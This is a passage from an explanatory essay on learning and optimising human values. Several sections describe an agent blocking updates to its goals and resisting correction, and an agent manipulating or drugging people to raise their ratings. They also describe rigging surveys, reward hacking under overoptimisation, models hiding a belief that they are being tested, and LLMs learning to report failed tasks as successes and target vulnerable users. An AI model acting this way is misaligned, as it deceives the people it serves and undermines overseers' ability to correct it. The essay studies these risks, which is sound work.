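Christiano and colleagues consider favouring the translator by having one person operate the vault, try to fool the others and then label what really happened. Suppose people could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitated this observer would give the wrong answer in training. But a reporter that imitated an ideal observer, who checks all 100, would be right every time in training and still miss tampering that no person could have thought of. They conclude that, in the worst case, giving people AI assistance to understand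 the examples wouldn't be enough either.

These arguments are about what training could produce, which may differ from what it usually produces. The researchers were looking for a method with no plausible counterexample, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. The translator has one advantage, which is that it only has to put into words what the predictor has already worked out about what is going on.

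### Would the AI share our concepts?

Wentworth thinks that many of our variables correspond to something real. The concept of a tree picks out a pattern that occurs in many places, and you can learn something about other trees by examining one. Even an alien or an AI with a very different model would have reason to notice that pattern. If such "natural abstractions" are common enough, the AI's variables should usually match ours. Wentworth hopes for a method that would report an error when no match exists, instead of returning a bad match. A match seems likely for the locked-in workers, because a model that predicts people has to keep track of who can leave a building. It seems less likely for "a fair charge", because residents who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether the charge is fair.

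Demski argues that an AI should learn a person's prior beliefs as well as her values, because otherwise it might act on beliefs she has no reason to accept. If an AI believed the moon was made of blue cheese, she could reasonably distrust its plans even if it had her values exactly right. Demski thinks this approach loses nothing when the AI's beliefs are good. If a traffic model's track record would convince her to trust it, the same record would convince an AI that started from her prior beliefs.

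Some researchers disliked giving an AI human beliefs because these are often irrational. Demski replies that he means the prior people would endorse on reflection, not one extracted from their behaviour. That answers the objection, but the AI must then also learn from people what they would endorse on reflection, which is probably harder to predict than how someone would rate a street.

Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the mathematics of learning agents, thinks it is a mistake to describe a person as having a fixed world model. People learn, so it is better to describe them as having a prior over many models, with values that make sense in all of them. In her proposal, the values refer to a coarse description of the world, and each detailed model comes with a rule for translating its states into the coarse ones. A resident who wants healthy air in her street might at first judge the air by its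 smell and later learn about fine particles. Her old and new models both classify the air as healthy or unhealthy, so her beliefs about what makes air healthy can change while she still wants healthy air.

Kosoy argues that an AI with the resident's values and prior can still do better than the resident, because it has different senses and actions, and its greater intelligence can count as access to a computer that the resident lacks. Kosoy's proposal leaves open what the AI could guarantee if two models fit every observation equally well but differ on something the resident values.

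A simpler reply to Wentworth is that a capable AI will understand language, so it will know what people mean by words like "free" and "happy". Today's language models make this more persuasive than it was in 2020. Wentworth answers, much as Muehlhauser answered Hibbard, that an AI can know what someone means without acting on it. Suppose an AI's training has made it maximise how often a woman presses a button, and she promises to press it if the AI designs a fusion power generator. The AI may understand exactly what she wants and still give her a design with side effects she is unlikely to notice until after she has pressed the button. To make the AI act on her meaning, its designers need a way to specify that meaning in its goal or training.

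The critic who raised this point considers that a problem of motivation. Wentworth agrees that getting an AI to follow a specification is a separate problem, but insists that somebody has to supply one. In Hibbard's design, the specification is the number the simulated residents return. The agent's model may include everything they mean by "a good city", but the formula uses that knowledge only where it affects the number.

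### Reading out what a model knows

If designers could read this knowledge directly, they could tell respondents the relevant facts. Researchers are now trying to read such knowledge from language models, which turn words into long lists of numbers, called activations, before producing words again.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train two copies of a language model together. One learns to describe an activation in ordinary language, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. This partly avoids the problem with the vault's reporter, because nobody labels the descriptions as true or false, so training doesn't reward a description just for matching what a person would conclude.

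The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models tested. They mentioned facts the model could infer from context, such as a user's occupation. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they also revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, reports signs of this unstated belief on 26 per cent of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark. The researchers confirmed the audit findings by other methods. In another test, AI agents investigating a model deliberately given bad aims outperformed the baselines when they had access to the descriptions.

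The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. As the commentary points out, they can contain false claims and can change with the network layer they come from, so auditors need to check recurring themes independently. The model in Hibbard's agent would also have to represent both that the contractor has locked the workers in and that the nurse believes they are free, so a description that mentioned free workers might refer to the world or only to her belief.

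Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, read individual neurons instead. This helped auditors find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The paper also examined "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A model can therefore answer as if it lacks information that is still in the network.

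Two leading laboratories have turned away from trying to explain neural networks completely. Google DeepMind's team described its move towards practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), and Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, which makes reading activations more important. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

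Even a fairly accurate tool would correct only part of the nurse's error. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 futures that look the same from her street involve locked-in workers, and that the tool correctly raises an alarm in 18 of those 20 (90 per cent) but also raises a false one in 49 of the other 980 (5 per cent). If the agent tells her about an alarm, she should put the chance of abuse at 18 in 67, or about 27 per cent. Her rating then falls from 0.688 to about 0.54, although a future in which the alarm is true is worth only 0.1 to her.

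The designers would also have to find out how often the tool was wrong. Auditors can test such tools on a model with a planted flaw, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did. In a simulated city, the designers would have to plant facts that residents would care about but couldn't see, so they could only test for harms that somebody had already thought of.

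## What happens when the agent searches for the highest-rated future?

Hibbard's agent compares an enormous number of futures and acts on the one with the highest predicted rating. A future can get a high predicted rating because it is good or because the model has overrated it. Auctions have the same problem, which economists call the winner's curse. If several companies estimate what an oil field is worth and the highest bid wins, the winner has probably overestimated the field and will pay too much for it.

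### Overestimates that arise by chance

Suppose every future open to the city would really be rated 0.50, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of 100 predictions will be about 0.13 too high on average, and the highest of a million about 0.24 too high. If the agent knows that the present city is rated 0.55 and compares 100 of these futures, it will typically find one with a predicted rating of about 0.63. It will then rebuild the city, and the actual rating will fall from 0.55 to 0.50.

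Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed this effect in decision-making generally. The disappointment gets smaller as the options' true values move further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their figures. Suppose the futures' true ratings also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.05 around 0.50:

| Futures compared | Winner's predicted rating | Winner's true rating |
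|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.84 | 0.67 |

The true ratings come from a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive for errors of this kind:

expected true rating = average + (predicted rating − average) × V ÷ (V + E)

V is the variance of the true ratings and E is the variance of the errors. They are equal here, so half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. As the search widens, the prediction overstates the winner's true rating by more, but the chosen future keeps getting better. If all errors were like this, a wider search would never leave the city worse off on average than a narrower one.

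### Rare large errors and unfamiliar futures

Normally distributed errors are rarely very large, and only about one in 3.5 million is more than five standard deviations too high. Extreme errors are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that they can cancel the benefit of searching. The proof assumes that errors are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values do. Under these conditions, as an agent requires higher and higher scores, the expected true value of the options it accepts returns to the average of all the options, because nearly every extreme score comes from an extreme error.

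Hibbard's ratings can't exceed 1, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the catastrophic version of the problem. But a bounded scale still allows rare, large errors. Suppose the model in the table also gives a rating of 1 to one future in 10,000, whatever that future is worth. The highest-rated of 100 futures is one of these errors only 1 per cent of the time. A million futures include about 100 of them, so the agent picks one, and its true rating averages 0.50, which wipes out the benefit of the search. The designers could miss the fault, because a test on 1,000 random futures has a 90 per cent chance of including none of these errors.

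Large errors are most likely where the model has the least data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and still prefers longer answers when they are already far too long. They call this extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a system that produces each of two ordinary outputs 49 per cent of the time and a strange one 2 per cent of the time. Each output's score is 60 per cent true acceptability and 40 per cent an irrelevant factor. Across the system's usual outputs, higher scores go with higher acceptability, so the score looks useful. But the strange output scores highest because of the irrelevant factor, so an optimiser produces it every time.

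### Futures that look better than they are

Better prediction would reduce these errors, but it wouldn't help with a future that the real residents would also overrate. Stuart Armstrong discusses such cases in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*. In his thought experiment, an AI tries to fool us by designing a "siren world", which looks attractive to anyone who inspects it but is actually bad. Armstrong argues that if such worlds are possible, an unconstrained search for the most attractive world may find one even when no AI is trying to deceive us.

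The example of the contractor who locks in its workers shows how this could happen. The night nurse, who couldn't see the building site, gave the same rating of 0.688 to the futures with and without the abuse. A search would break this tie. Forced labour is cheap, so the abusive plan can pay for trees and a quieter road surface on her street, which raise her rating to 0.75. The agent chooses that plan for these improvements, without aiming to deceive her.

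*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) quotes Stuart Russell on the general pattern: an optimiser often gives extreme values to variables its objective leaves out. The nurse's rating leaves out what she can't see, so the agent will sacrifice any amount of that to slightly improve what she can see. This happens only when improving one means sacrificing the other. If well-treated workers built noticeably better roads, searching for good-looking roads would favour treating workers well.

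Armstrong recommends constrained or imperfect searches. Suppose one future in 1,000 is truly good, one in a million is a siren (a bad future that looks good), and every siren scores higher than every good future. An agent that examines 5,000 random futures has a 99 per cent chance of finding a good one and a 0.5 per cent chance of finding a siren. An agent that examines ten million will almost certainly find a siren and choose it. But this advice works only if sirens are much rarer than good futures, and nobody knows whether they are.

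### Would the agent ever choose extinction?

Hibbard argues that the agent will never cause human extinction because nearly everyone would rate it close to zero. Ordinary random errors in the predicted ratings don't undermine this argument. If people would rate extinction 0.02 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest predicted rating among a trillion futures in which humans go extinct would be only about 0.38.

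A large error about one kind of scene is more dangerous. The agent shows residents a street rather than asking them to rate the word "extinction", and after extinction the street is quiet and the air is clean. A model that has learned that people like quiet streets and clean air could predict a rating of 0.9, unless it also predicts that they would notice everyone was gone. No one has toured such a world, but many people have said that extinction would be terrible, and a capable model would probably infer that they would rate the scene low. It has to do so for almost every version of an extinct world that the agent considers, because the search will pick out the versions where it wrongly predicts a high rating.

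The scene must also reveal that people are gone. Soares criticises Hibbard's earlier proposal, from 2001, for a machine that would learn to recognise happy faces, voices and body language and then try to produce as many as possible, because it could fill the world with animatronic figures. Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw. His simulated residents are harder to fool than a face recogniser because they can talk to the passers-by, though only briefly. They must also rate the whole world and not just their own lives. In a future two centuries away they would be dead in any case, so ratings of their own lives couldn't distinguish human extinction from survival.

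Even perfect ratings don't fully protect against extinction that comes late. Suppose each step is a month, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and we ignore the function f. One plan is rated 0.90 a month for 500 months, about 42 years, and then everyone dies. Another is rated 0.85 a month forever. The first plan's discounted total is 89.4 and the second's is 85, so the agent chooses the first. Residents who tour month 499 see only that month, so their ratings can't reflect the extinction that follows. With γ = 0.999, the second plan has the higher total, 850 to 354, which supports Hibbard's preference for a γ close to 1. But a higher γ also makes small errors in predicting events more harmful.

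The rating scale creates a similar problem with risk. A plan that would rate 0.90 but has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction at the start has an expected rating of about 0.855, so the agent prefers it to a safe plan rated 0.85. Many people would choose the safe plan. On a scale from 0 to 1, extinction can be rated at most 1 point below the best future, however much worse people think it is.

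In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) are far more pessimistic than Hibbard. They study an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed score for outcomes. Under their conditions, random behaviour is harmless because causing a catastrophe takes skill. In one example, an AI running an electricity grid must reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety limits that trigger them, which puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

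They prove that a safe score must contain at least D ÷ p bits of information about what its designers want. p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. D depends on how far optimising an arbitrary goal falls short of the safety threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the arbitrary goal yields about 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the score then needs at least 2.3 million bits. A rating given to two decimal places carries at most 6.7 bits, so supplying that much information would take at least 350,000 or so ratings.

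A city's agent could collect that many, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be vastly higher. Their main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. They extend it to groups of outcomes that share a value, but still assume that knowing one group's value doesn't help predict another's. Hibbard relies on the model generalising much further than this. Once it has learned that people abhor extinction, it can rate an immense number of futures as bad, provided it recognises each of them as extinction.

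### What happens to the true score as optimisation increases

Most of the experimental evidence comes from the reward models that chatbot developers use. Gao and colleagues tested how far developers could optimise against such a model. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at that scale, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller "proxy" models on its judgements. They then either sampled n answers from a language model and kept the one the proxy scored highest, a method called best-of-n, or trained the language model to raise the proxy's score.

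As optimisation increased, the proxy's score went on rising, while the true score, given by the large model, rose and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimisation. For best-of-n, the gain in the true score followed

gain = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised behaviour and the original behaviour, and α and β are constants for each proxy. The gain peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. They attribute the eventual fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. Larger proxies and more data raised the peak, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. The experiment couldn't detect anything like a siren world, because it treated the large model's judgement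 as the truth.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that under best-of-n the true score has at most one turning point as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In one experiment they made a proxy accurate except among its highest-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true score. A proxy that is wrong only about its top 5 per cent of answers would do well in most tests, but the answer it rates highest out of 50 comes from that 5 per cent 92 per cent of the time.

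More data helps surprisingly slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the gain in the true score can't exceed

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true scores, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of human comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a question. With 1,000 relevant comparisons (pM), the limit set by the data is 3.9σ, and with a million it is 5.4σ. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable true score grew at about the predicted rate. Like Marklund and colleagues, they assume in the proof that the true scores of different options are independent, so a world model that generalises well could do better.

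Training can also do much more damage than these gentle curves suggest. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model trained on a flawed score. Its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points, while its answers became longer and used more citations and legal jargon.

In the closest experiment to Hibbard's design, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*) had a simulated robot arm propose up to 75 actions, predict the result of each in a physics simulator, and carry out the one with the best score for progress and safety. They then added errors to the simulator that made the predictions. Across 60 tasks, going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8 to 49.8 per cent with an accurate simulator, and to 47.0 per cent with the faulty ones. The search still helped on average, but it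 did harm on some tasks. In one group of tasks, safe completion fell from 82 to 70 per cent as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75.

Khattar and colleagues also tried a rule that allowed only actions the simulator predicted to be safe. Across the same set of decisions, with one type of error, the rule let through an unsafe action in 95 decisions when there were five candidates and in 161 when there were 75 candidates. Banning every future that the model predicts people would abhor has the same weakness, because a wider search finds more of the futures the model is wrong about.

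### Limits on the search, and what they cost

The agent could penalise uncertainty. Gao and colleagues' formula already does this if the agent knows how large its errors tend to be. Take the futures in the table, whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 0.05 around 0.50. A familiar plan with a predicted rating of 0.70 and a typical error of 0.02 has an expected true rating of 0.67. A novel plan with a predicted rating of 0.80 and a typical error of 0.10 has an expected true rating of only 0.56, so the agent picks the familiar plan. However, it will also reject novel plans that are excellent, and it needs accurate estimates of its own errors. The simulated people in Park and colleagues' study repeated their answers far more consistently than real people do, which would make the agent too confident.

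Comparing several models exposes errors that they don't share. Earlier studies reviewed by Aouad and colleagues found that such comparisons reduce overoptimisation. Suppose each of five models wrongly gives a rating of 1 to one future in 10,000, and the agent uses the lowest of the five ratings. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, all five will almost never be wrong about the same future. But if they share a tenth of their mistakes, all five will wrongly give a 1 to one future in 100,000, and a search through a million futures will find about ten of these. Shared mistakes are likely, because sixteen language models together predicted survey answers little better than the best one alone. Using the lowest rating also makes the agent reject any plan that a single model underrates.

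Neither method helps against siren worlds. Good models would agree, confidently and correctly, that residents would give a siren a high rating.

The agent can also choose at random among the good candidates, favouring those with higher scores. In the robot experiment, this raised safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 per cent for one type of simulator error, but only from 44.5 to 45.8 per cent for another. Always taking the top score with the accurate simulator achieved less than 53.0 per cent, so some of the gain probably came from something other than avoiding overestimates. The best amount of randomness differed between the types of error, and too much discards useful information in the model's predictions. Kwa and colleagues' theorem about heavy tails also applies to an agent that picks at random from everything above a very high threshold.

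Designers can also keep the agent close to familiar behaviour, such as what the city's planners would do, by limiting its KL divergence from that behaviour. If the planners would choose a plan with probability q, an agent certain to choose it has a divergence of ln(1 ÷ q). A limit of 3 therefore rules out committing to any plan that the planners would choose less than 5 per cent of the time. That excludes many strange mistakes, but also most ideas the planners would never have had. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalising divergence did no better than stopping the optimisation early. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are heavy-tailed, an agent can raise its score enormously while staying very close to the original behaviour and achieving nothing of value.

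Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, there is a score and a limited amount of optimisation that together do better than acting blindly. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The proof doesn't show where to stop. Khalaf and colleagues' method can find the stopping point, but it needs true scores for a sample of options. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes deciding how far to search by checking how true quality changes with rank among the top-scoring candidates. For Hibbard's agent, those candidates are futures that nobody has lived in, so their true ratings are the hardest to obtain.

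## Can the agent gain by changing people or what it learns about them?

Residents are part of the world the agent acts on, so besides searching for futures they would rate highly, it could raise its score by changing the residents or by steering what it learns about them.

### People who are easy to please

In the first version of Hibbard's formula, the agent asks each simulated person in a possible future to rate their own recent life. If better buses would raise the average rating from 0.6 to 0.7, but a drug in the water supply would make people rate any life 0.95, the agent would choose the drug. In his book, Hibbard illustrates the problem with an AI that a man rewards for helping him, and that then operates on the man's brain so that he rewards it whether or not it helps.

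*Optimisation in manipulating humans* describes two possible results of such tampering. People could become *engineered fanatics*, who want one particular thing, or *yes-men*, who agree to anything the AI suggests. Turning people into yes-men would help an AI with almost any goal that depends on their approval.

An agent that looks far ahead would even accept a long period of low ratings in order to change people. Suppose the change takes ten months, during which monthly ratings fall from 0.6 to 0.2, and afterwards they stay at 0.9 forever. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted rating is 4.4 if the agent changes people and 6 if it leaves them alone, so it leaves them alone. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are 83 and 60, so it changes them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a general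 version of this result for a person who can change only once, and permanently. If the person's long-run average rating would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an agent with a long enough horizon will bring the change about. Hibbard wants a discount factor close to 1, which would have made his first formula more dangerous.

### Judging by people as they are now

Hibbard's fix is to have people's current selves rate the future. Whatever the agent does to the bus passenger next year, her rating comes from who she was before it acted. If she toured a city of drugged neighbours, she would probably give it a low rating.

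The list of people whose ratings count is also fixed when the acting agent starts work. Otherwise the agent could create many new people who were easy to please. Children born later have no say at first, so their interests count only as far as people on the list care about them. Hibbard suggests that the people already on the list decide by consensus whom to add. They could admit new kinds of beings as well as newborn children.

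The average also needs a rule for deaths. Suppose four residents rate a future 0.9 and a fifth rates it 0.1, for an average of 0.74. If the agent dropped people from the average when they died, the fifth resident's death would raise it to 0.90. Hibbard keeps the dead on the list with a rating of 0, so the average falls to 0.72. This removes the incentive to kill dissatisfied people but gives them little protection, because the death lowers the average by only 0.02 unless other residents object to it. The rule matters only if the agent predicts ratings that people will give later, since everyone on the original list is alive at the start.

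Even when present people are the judges, the agent can still influence them to some extent. The bus passenger judges a future by exploring it, and the agent's actions determine what that future contains. If she explores a street full of skilful persuasion, she might be won over by it.

An assistant that serves people's present wishes can also lead them into lives that make them unhappy. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that judged everything by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

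### Values that go out of date

An agent with permanently fixed judges would ignore changes in people's values. Hibbard thinks people would consider it a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world by values that people no longer held, and asks whether we would want to live by the prejudices of past centuries. In Stockholm, most of the public opposed the congestion charge before it began but later came to support it. An agent that had fixed its judges before the charge began would have kept treating most of the public as opponents.

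Hibbard's agent relearns people's values periodically for this reason, but relearning may not free people from values that the agent has helped to maintain. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would turn him into someone who does. If an AI first learns his values after he has become a conspiracy theorist, it will keep showing him such material and try to win him back if he loses interest, so he will still say he wants more when it asks him again.

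Preventing the agent from changing people at all would also rule out changes they might welcome. Hibbard expects advanced AI to reduce poverty and improve education, and hopes this will bring people closer to agreement about the common good. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that moral education and democratic institutions deliberately shape what people want, and argues that no system structuring people's interactions is neutral. Designers would have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

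Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count, including these four:

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI gains by making the person easier to please |
| The person at the start | Old values can become locked in |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help the person develop better values than they would have reached alone |
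| Every version the person could become, all of whom must prefer the AI's plan to inaction | The AI may have to do nothing |

All eight either risk unwanted influence or make the AI too cautious to be useful in many situations. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably well without having solved this problem.

### Why an agent might block its own update

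Relearning creates a conflict between the agent's current utility function and its future one. Suppose the current function assigns 0.8 a month to the ring road and 0.5 to the congestion charge. The agent predicts that residents will come to prefer the charge, and that after its next update it will switch from the ring road to the charge. By its current function, it would then lose 0.3 a month, or 30 in total with a monthly discount factor of 0.99. The agent therefore has a reason to disable the update or to stop residents from changing their minds.

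Hibbard calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. The agent is defined to update its utility function, whether or not doing so scores well under the current one. But it chooses its actions by the current function, and some of those actions could prevent the update.

Hibbard proves in his book that an ideal agent with unlimited computing power would choose to keep its decision rule even if it could replace it, because it would judge any replacement by its current utility function. This is reassuring if the function is right, but it gives the agent a motive to resist correction if the function is out of date.

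An agent that followed Hibbard's planning rules literally would not notice the conflict, because those rules assume it will always choose actions using its current function. But a capable agent's world model would probably include the agent itself, and the agent could then predict the update to its function.

The two-agent design reduces the problem because the designers can let the learning agent observe for longer, or give it more computing power, before the acting agent starts. A more accurate first utility function leaves less for an update to correct, so the acting agent gains less by blocking the update. However, the utility function still needs updating when people later change their minds.

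### Penalising changes to people

In his 2015 paper on self-modelling agents, Hibbard describes a dilemma in choosing the judges. If the judges are always the current people, the agent has a reason to change those people. If it plans with one fixed set of judges but its definition keeps replacing them, it has a reason to prevent this. He proposes using current people but giving a value of 0 to any action that raises ratings by changing the people who give them.

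To detect such actions, the agent compares how people before and after an action would rate the same events. Suppose residents before the action would give the following years an average rating of 0.50. Asked about the same years, residents one year later would say 0.20, residents two years later 0.50, and residents three years later 0.65. The differences are −0.30, 0 and +0.15. Hibbard offers three possible tests:

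| The action passes if | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No difference is above 0 | The third is +0.15 | Fails |
| The differences add up to 0 or less | −0.30 + 0 + 0.15 = −0.15 | Passes |
| The sum is 0 or less when later differences count more | 1 × (−0.30) + 2 × 0 + 3 × 0.15 = +0.15 | Fails |

None of the tests distinguishes minds changed by manipulation from minds changed by experience. Support for Stockholm's charge rose after residents had lived with it, so the strictest test would have given the trial a value of 0. The tests also compare people before and after the action, rather than with and without it, so they would penalise the action even if something else had changed people's minds.

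The agent learns which kinds of action score 0 from its record of past actions, and must then recognise new actions of those kinds. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that it always would.

### When can an agent steer what it learns?

An agent can also influence its future goal without changing anyone. Suppose the designers don't know whether residents care more about fast journeys or quiet streets. They consider the two equally likely and plan to settle the question with a survey, after which the agent will pursue whichever goal wins. It can achieve 0.9 if the goal is fast journeys, but only 0.5 if it is quiet streets. With an honest survey, it expects

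0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

If the agent can word the questions so that fast journeys always win, it expects a rating of 0.9. This is 0.2 higher than it expects without steering the survey, so it would steer whenever doing so lowers the rating by less than 0.2 in other ways. Residents who want quiet streets would then get the wrong city. If they would rate that city 0.2, the true expected rating with steering is only 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

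*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that would prevent this. The paper studies an agent that acts while still learning its reward function. After any complete history h, the learning process gives each candidate reward function R a probability, P(R | h).

The process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change the expected result of learning. This expected result is the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by the probability that the agent will end up with each one. The survey is riggable because the agent can raise the probability of ending up with the reward function for fast journeys from 0.5 to 1.

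The process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world determine which reward function is right, and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where μ stands for each environment the agent might be in. An honest survey would meet this condition if its result depended only on what residents already valued.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose the designers would also accept a coin toss in place of the survey. The odds are still even, so the agent can't favour either goal, but the toss reveals nothing about the residents. Armstrong and colleagues give a worse example, in which a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can switch the rule so that it gets the reward if the other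 side wins. A white win and a black win are still equally likely to be the rewarded result, but the agent makes the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

They also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same best behaviour. The facts in the uninfluenceable process can be very artificial, though, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent is learning what its designers intended.

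### Pointless questions and avoided ones

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas with a simulated agent on a small grid. It received a reward of 10 for collecting money if its proper career was banking, or 1 for collecting a stethoscope if it was medicine. Each move reduced its reward by 0.1. It could ask its mother or father which career was right, and the first answer was final. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct and compared the ordinary agent with one that pursued the career she would name, whether or not it asked her.

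| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Its own expected score | Its true score | The other agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banking, father medicine | Ask the mother, although it knew her answer | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both medicine | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father, who was nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

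In the second case, the agent could predict that either parent would say medicine. But until it asked, its goal remained an even mixture of the two careers, so it received half the value of the money.

An agent that can rig its learning may even accept a loss that is certain under every candidate goal. If the mother would say banking and the father medicine, the agent would ask the mother even if doing so lowered its reward by 1 for either career, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never accepts such a loss.

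Hibbard's learning rule could also give an agent a reason to avoid questions, because it keeps only the most probable program. Suppose a program in which residents want fast journeys has a probability of 0.6, and one in which they want quiet streets has a probability of 0.4. The agent expects to score 0.9 under the first program and 0.5 under the second. If it asks nothing, it keeps the first program and expects 0.9. If it asks a question that reveals the truth, it expects 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. An agent that could foresee its own updates would therefore rather not ask. If it instead maximised the average of the two goals, weighted by their probabilities, asking a question that carried no penalty and got an honest answer could never lower its expected score.

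### Goals that the agent can't rewrite

As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues define the goal by what would have happened without the agent's interference. They give the example of a goal written in an envelope. If the agent must pursue the goal that someone wrote there an hour ago, it can't influence the goal. If it must pursue whatever the envelope contains in an hour's time, it can write its own goal. If it must pursue what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing in the real envelope.

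The agent cannot influence Hibbard's fixed judges, but it can still influence what it learns through periodic relearning. To apply the remedy to a city, the agent would have to predict what residents would have come to value if it had never acted. After twenty years of new roads and schools, the people in those predictions would have lived very different lives from the real residents.

The remedy also makes correction harder. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, the agent can almost certainly rig it. Designers who want to prevent rigging therefore have to decide much of the process in advance, including what counts as asking someone.

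In Christiano's proposal, an AI maximises whatever a simulated person decides after very long deliberation. One objection is that the AI might influence her decision even though it can't reach her. She has a powerful computer and might use it to predict what the AI would do with her answer. Her decision would then depend partly on the AI's behaviour, so the AI might behave in whatever way led her to choose an easy goal.

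The reply is that the simulation should take no input from the AI, and that the person should not run a copy of the AI, or any other unsafe AI, inside it. This blocks the obvious ways for the AI to influence the simulation, but it depends on her judgement, because she might decide that reasoning about the AI would help her choose a better goal. Hibbard's respondents answer too quickly to reason so elaborately, but the scenes they explore depend on the agent's actions.

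### Do language models learn to influence their raters?

Training a language model to win approval gives it an incentive like the one in Hibbard's first formula, because people rate the model after it has had a chance to influence them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training on a simulated user's thumbs up or thumbs down. They mostly used Llama 3 8B, a small, safety-trained model that behaved well in nearly all the situations before this training.

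Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The models learned to report success when a task had failed, agree with extreme opinions, and encourage harmful choices when this brought better ratings. In one experiment, only 2 per cent of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, and the model learned to recognise them from the context and treat the others normally. An average over all users could easily hide the harmful behaviour.

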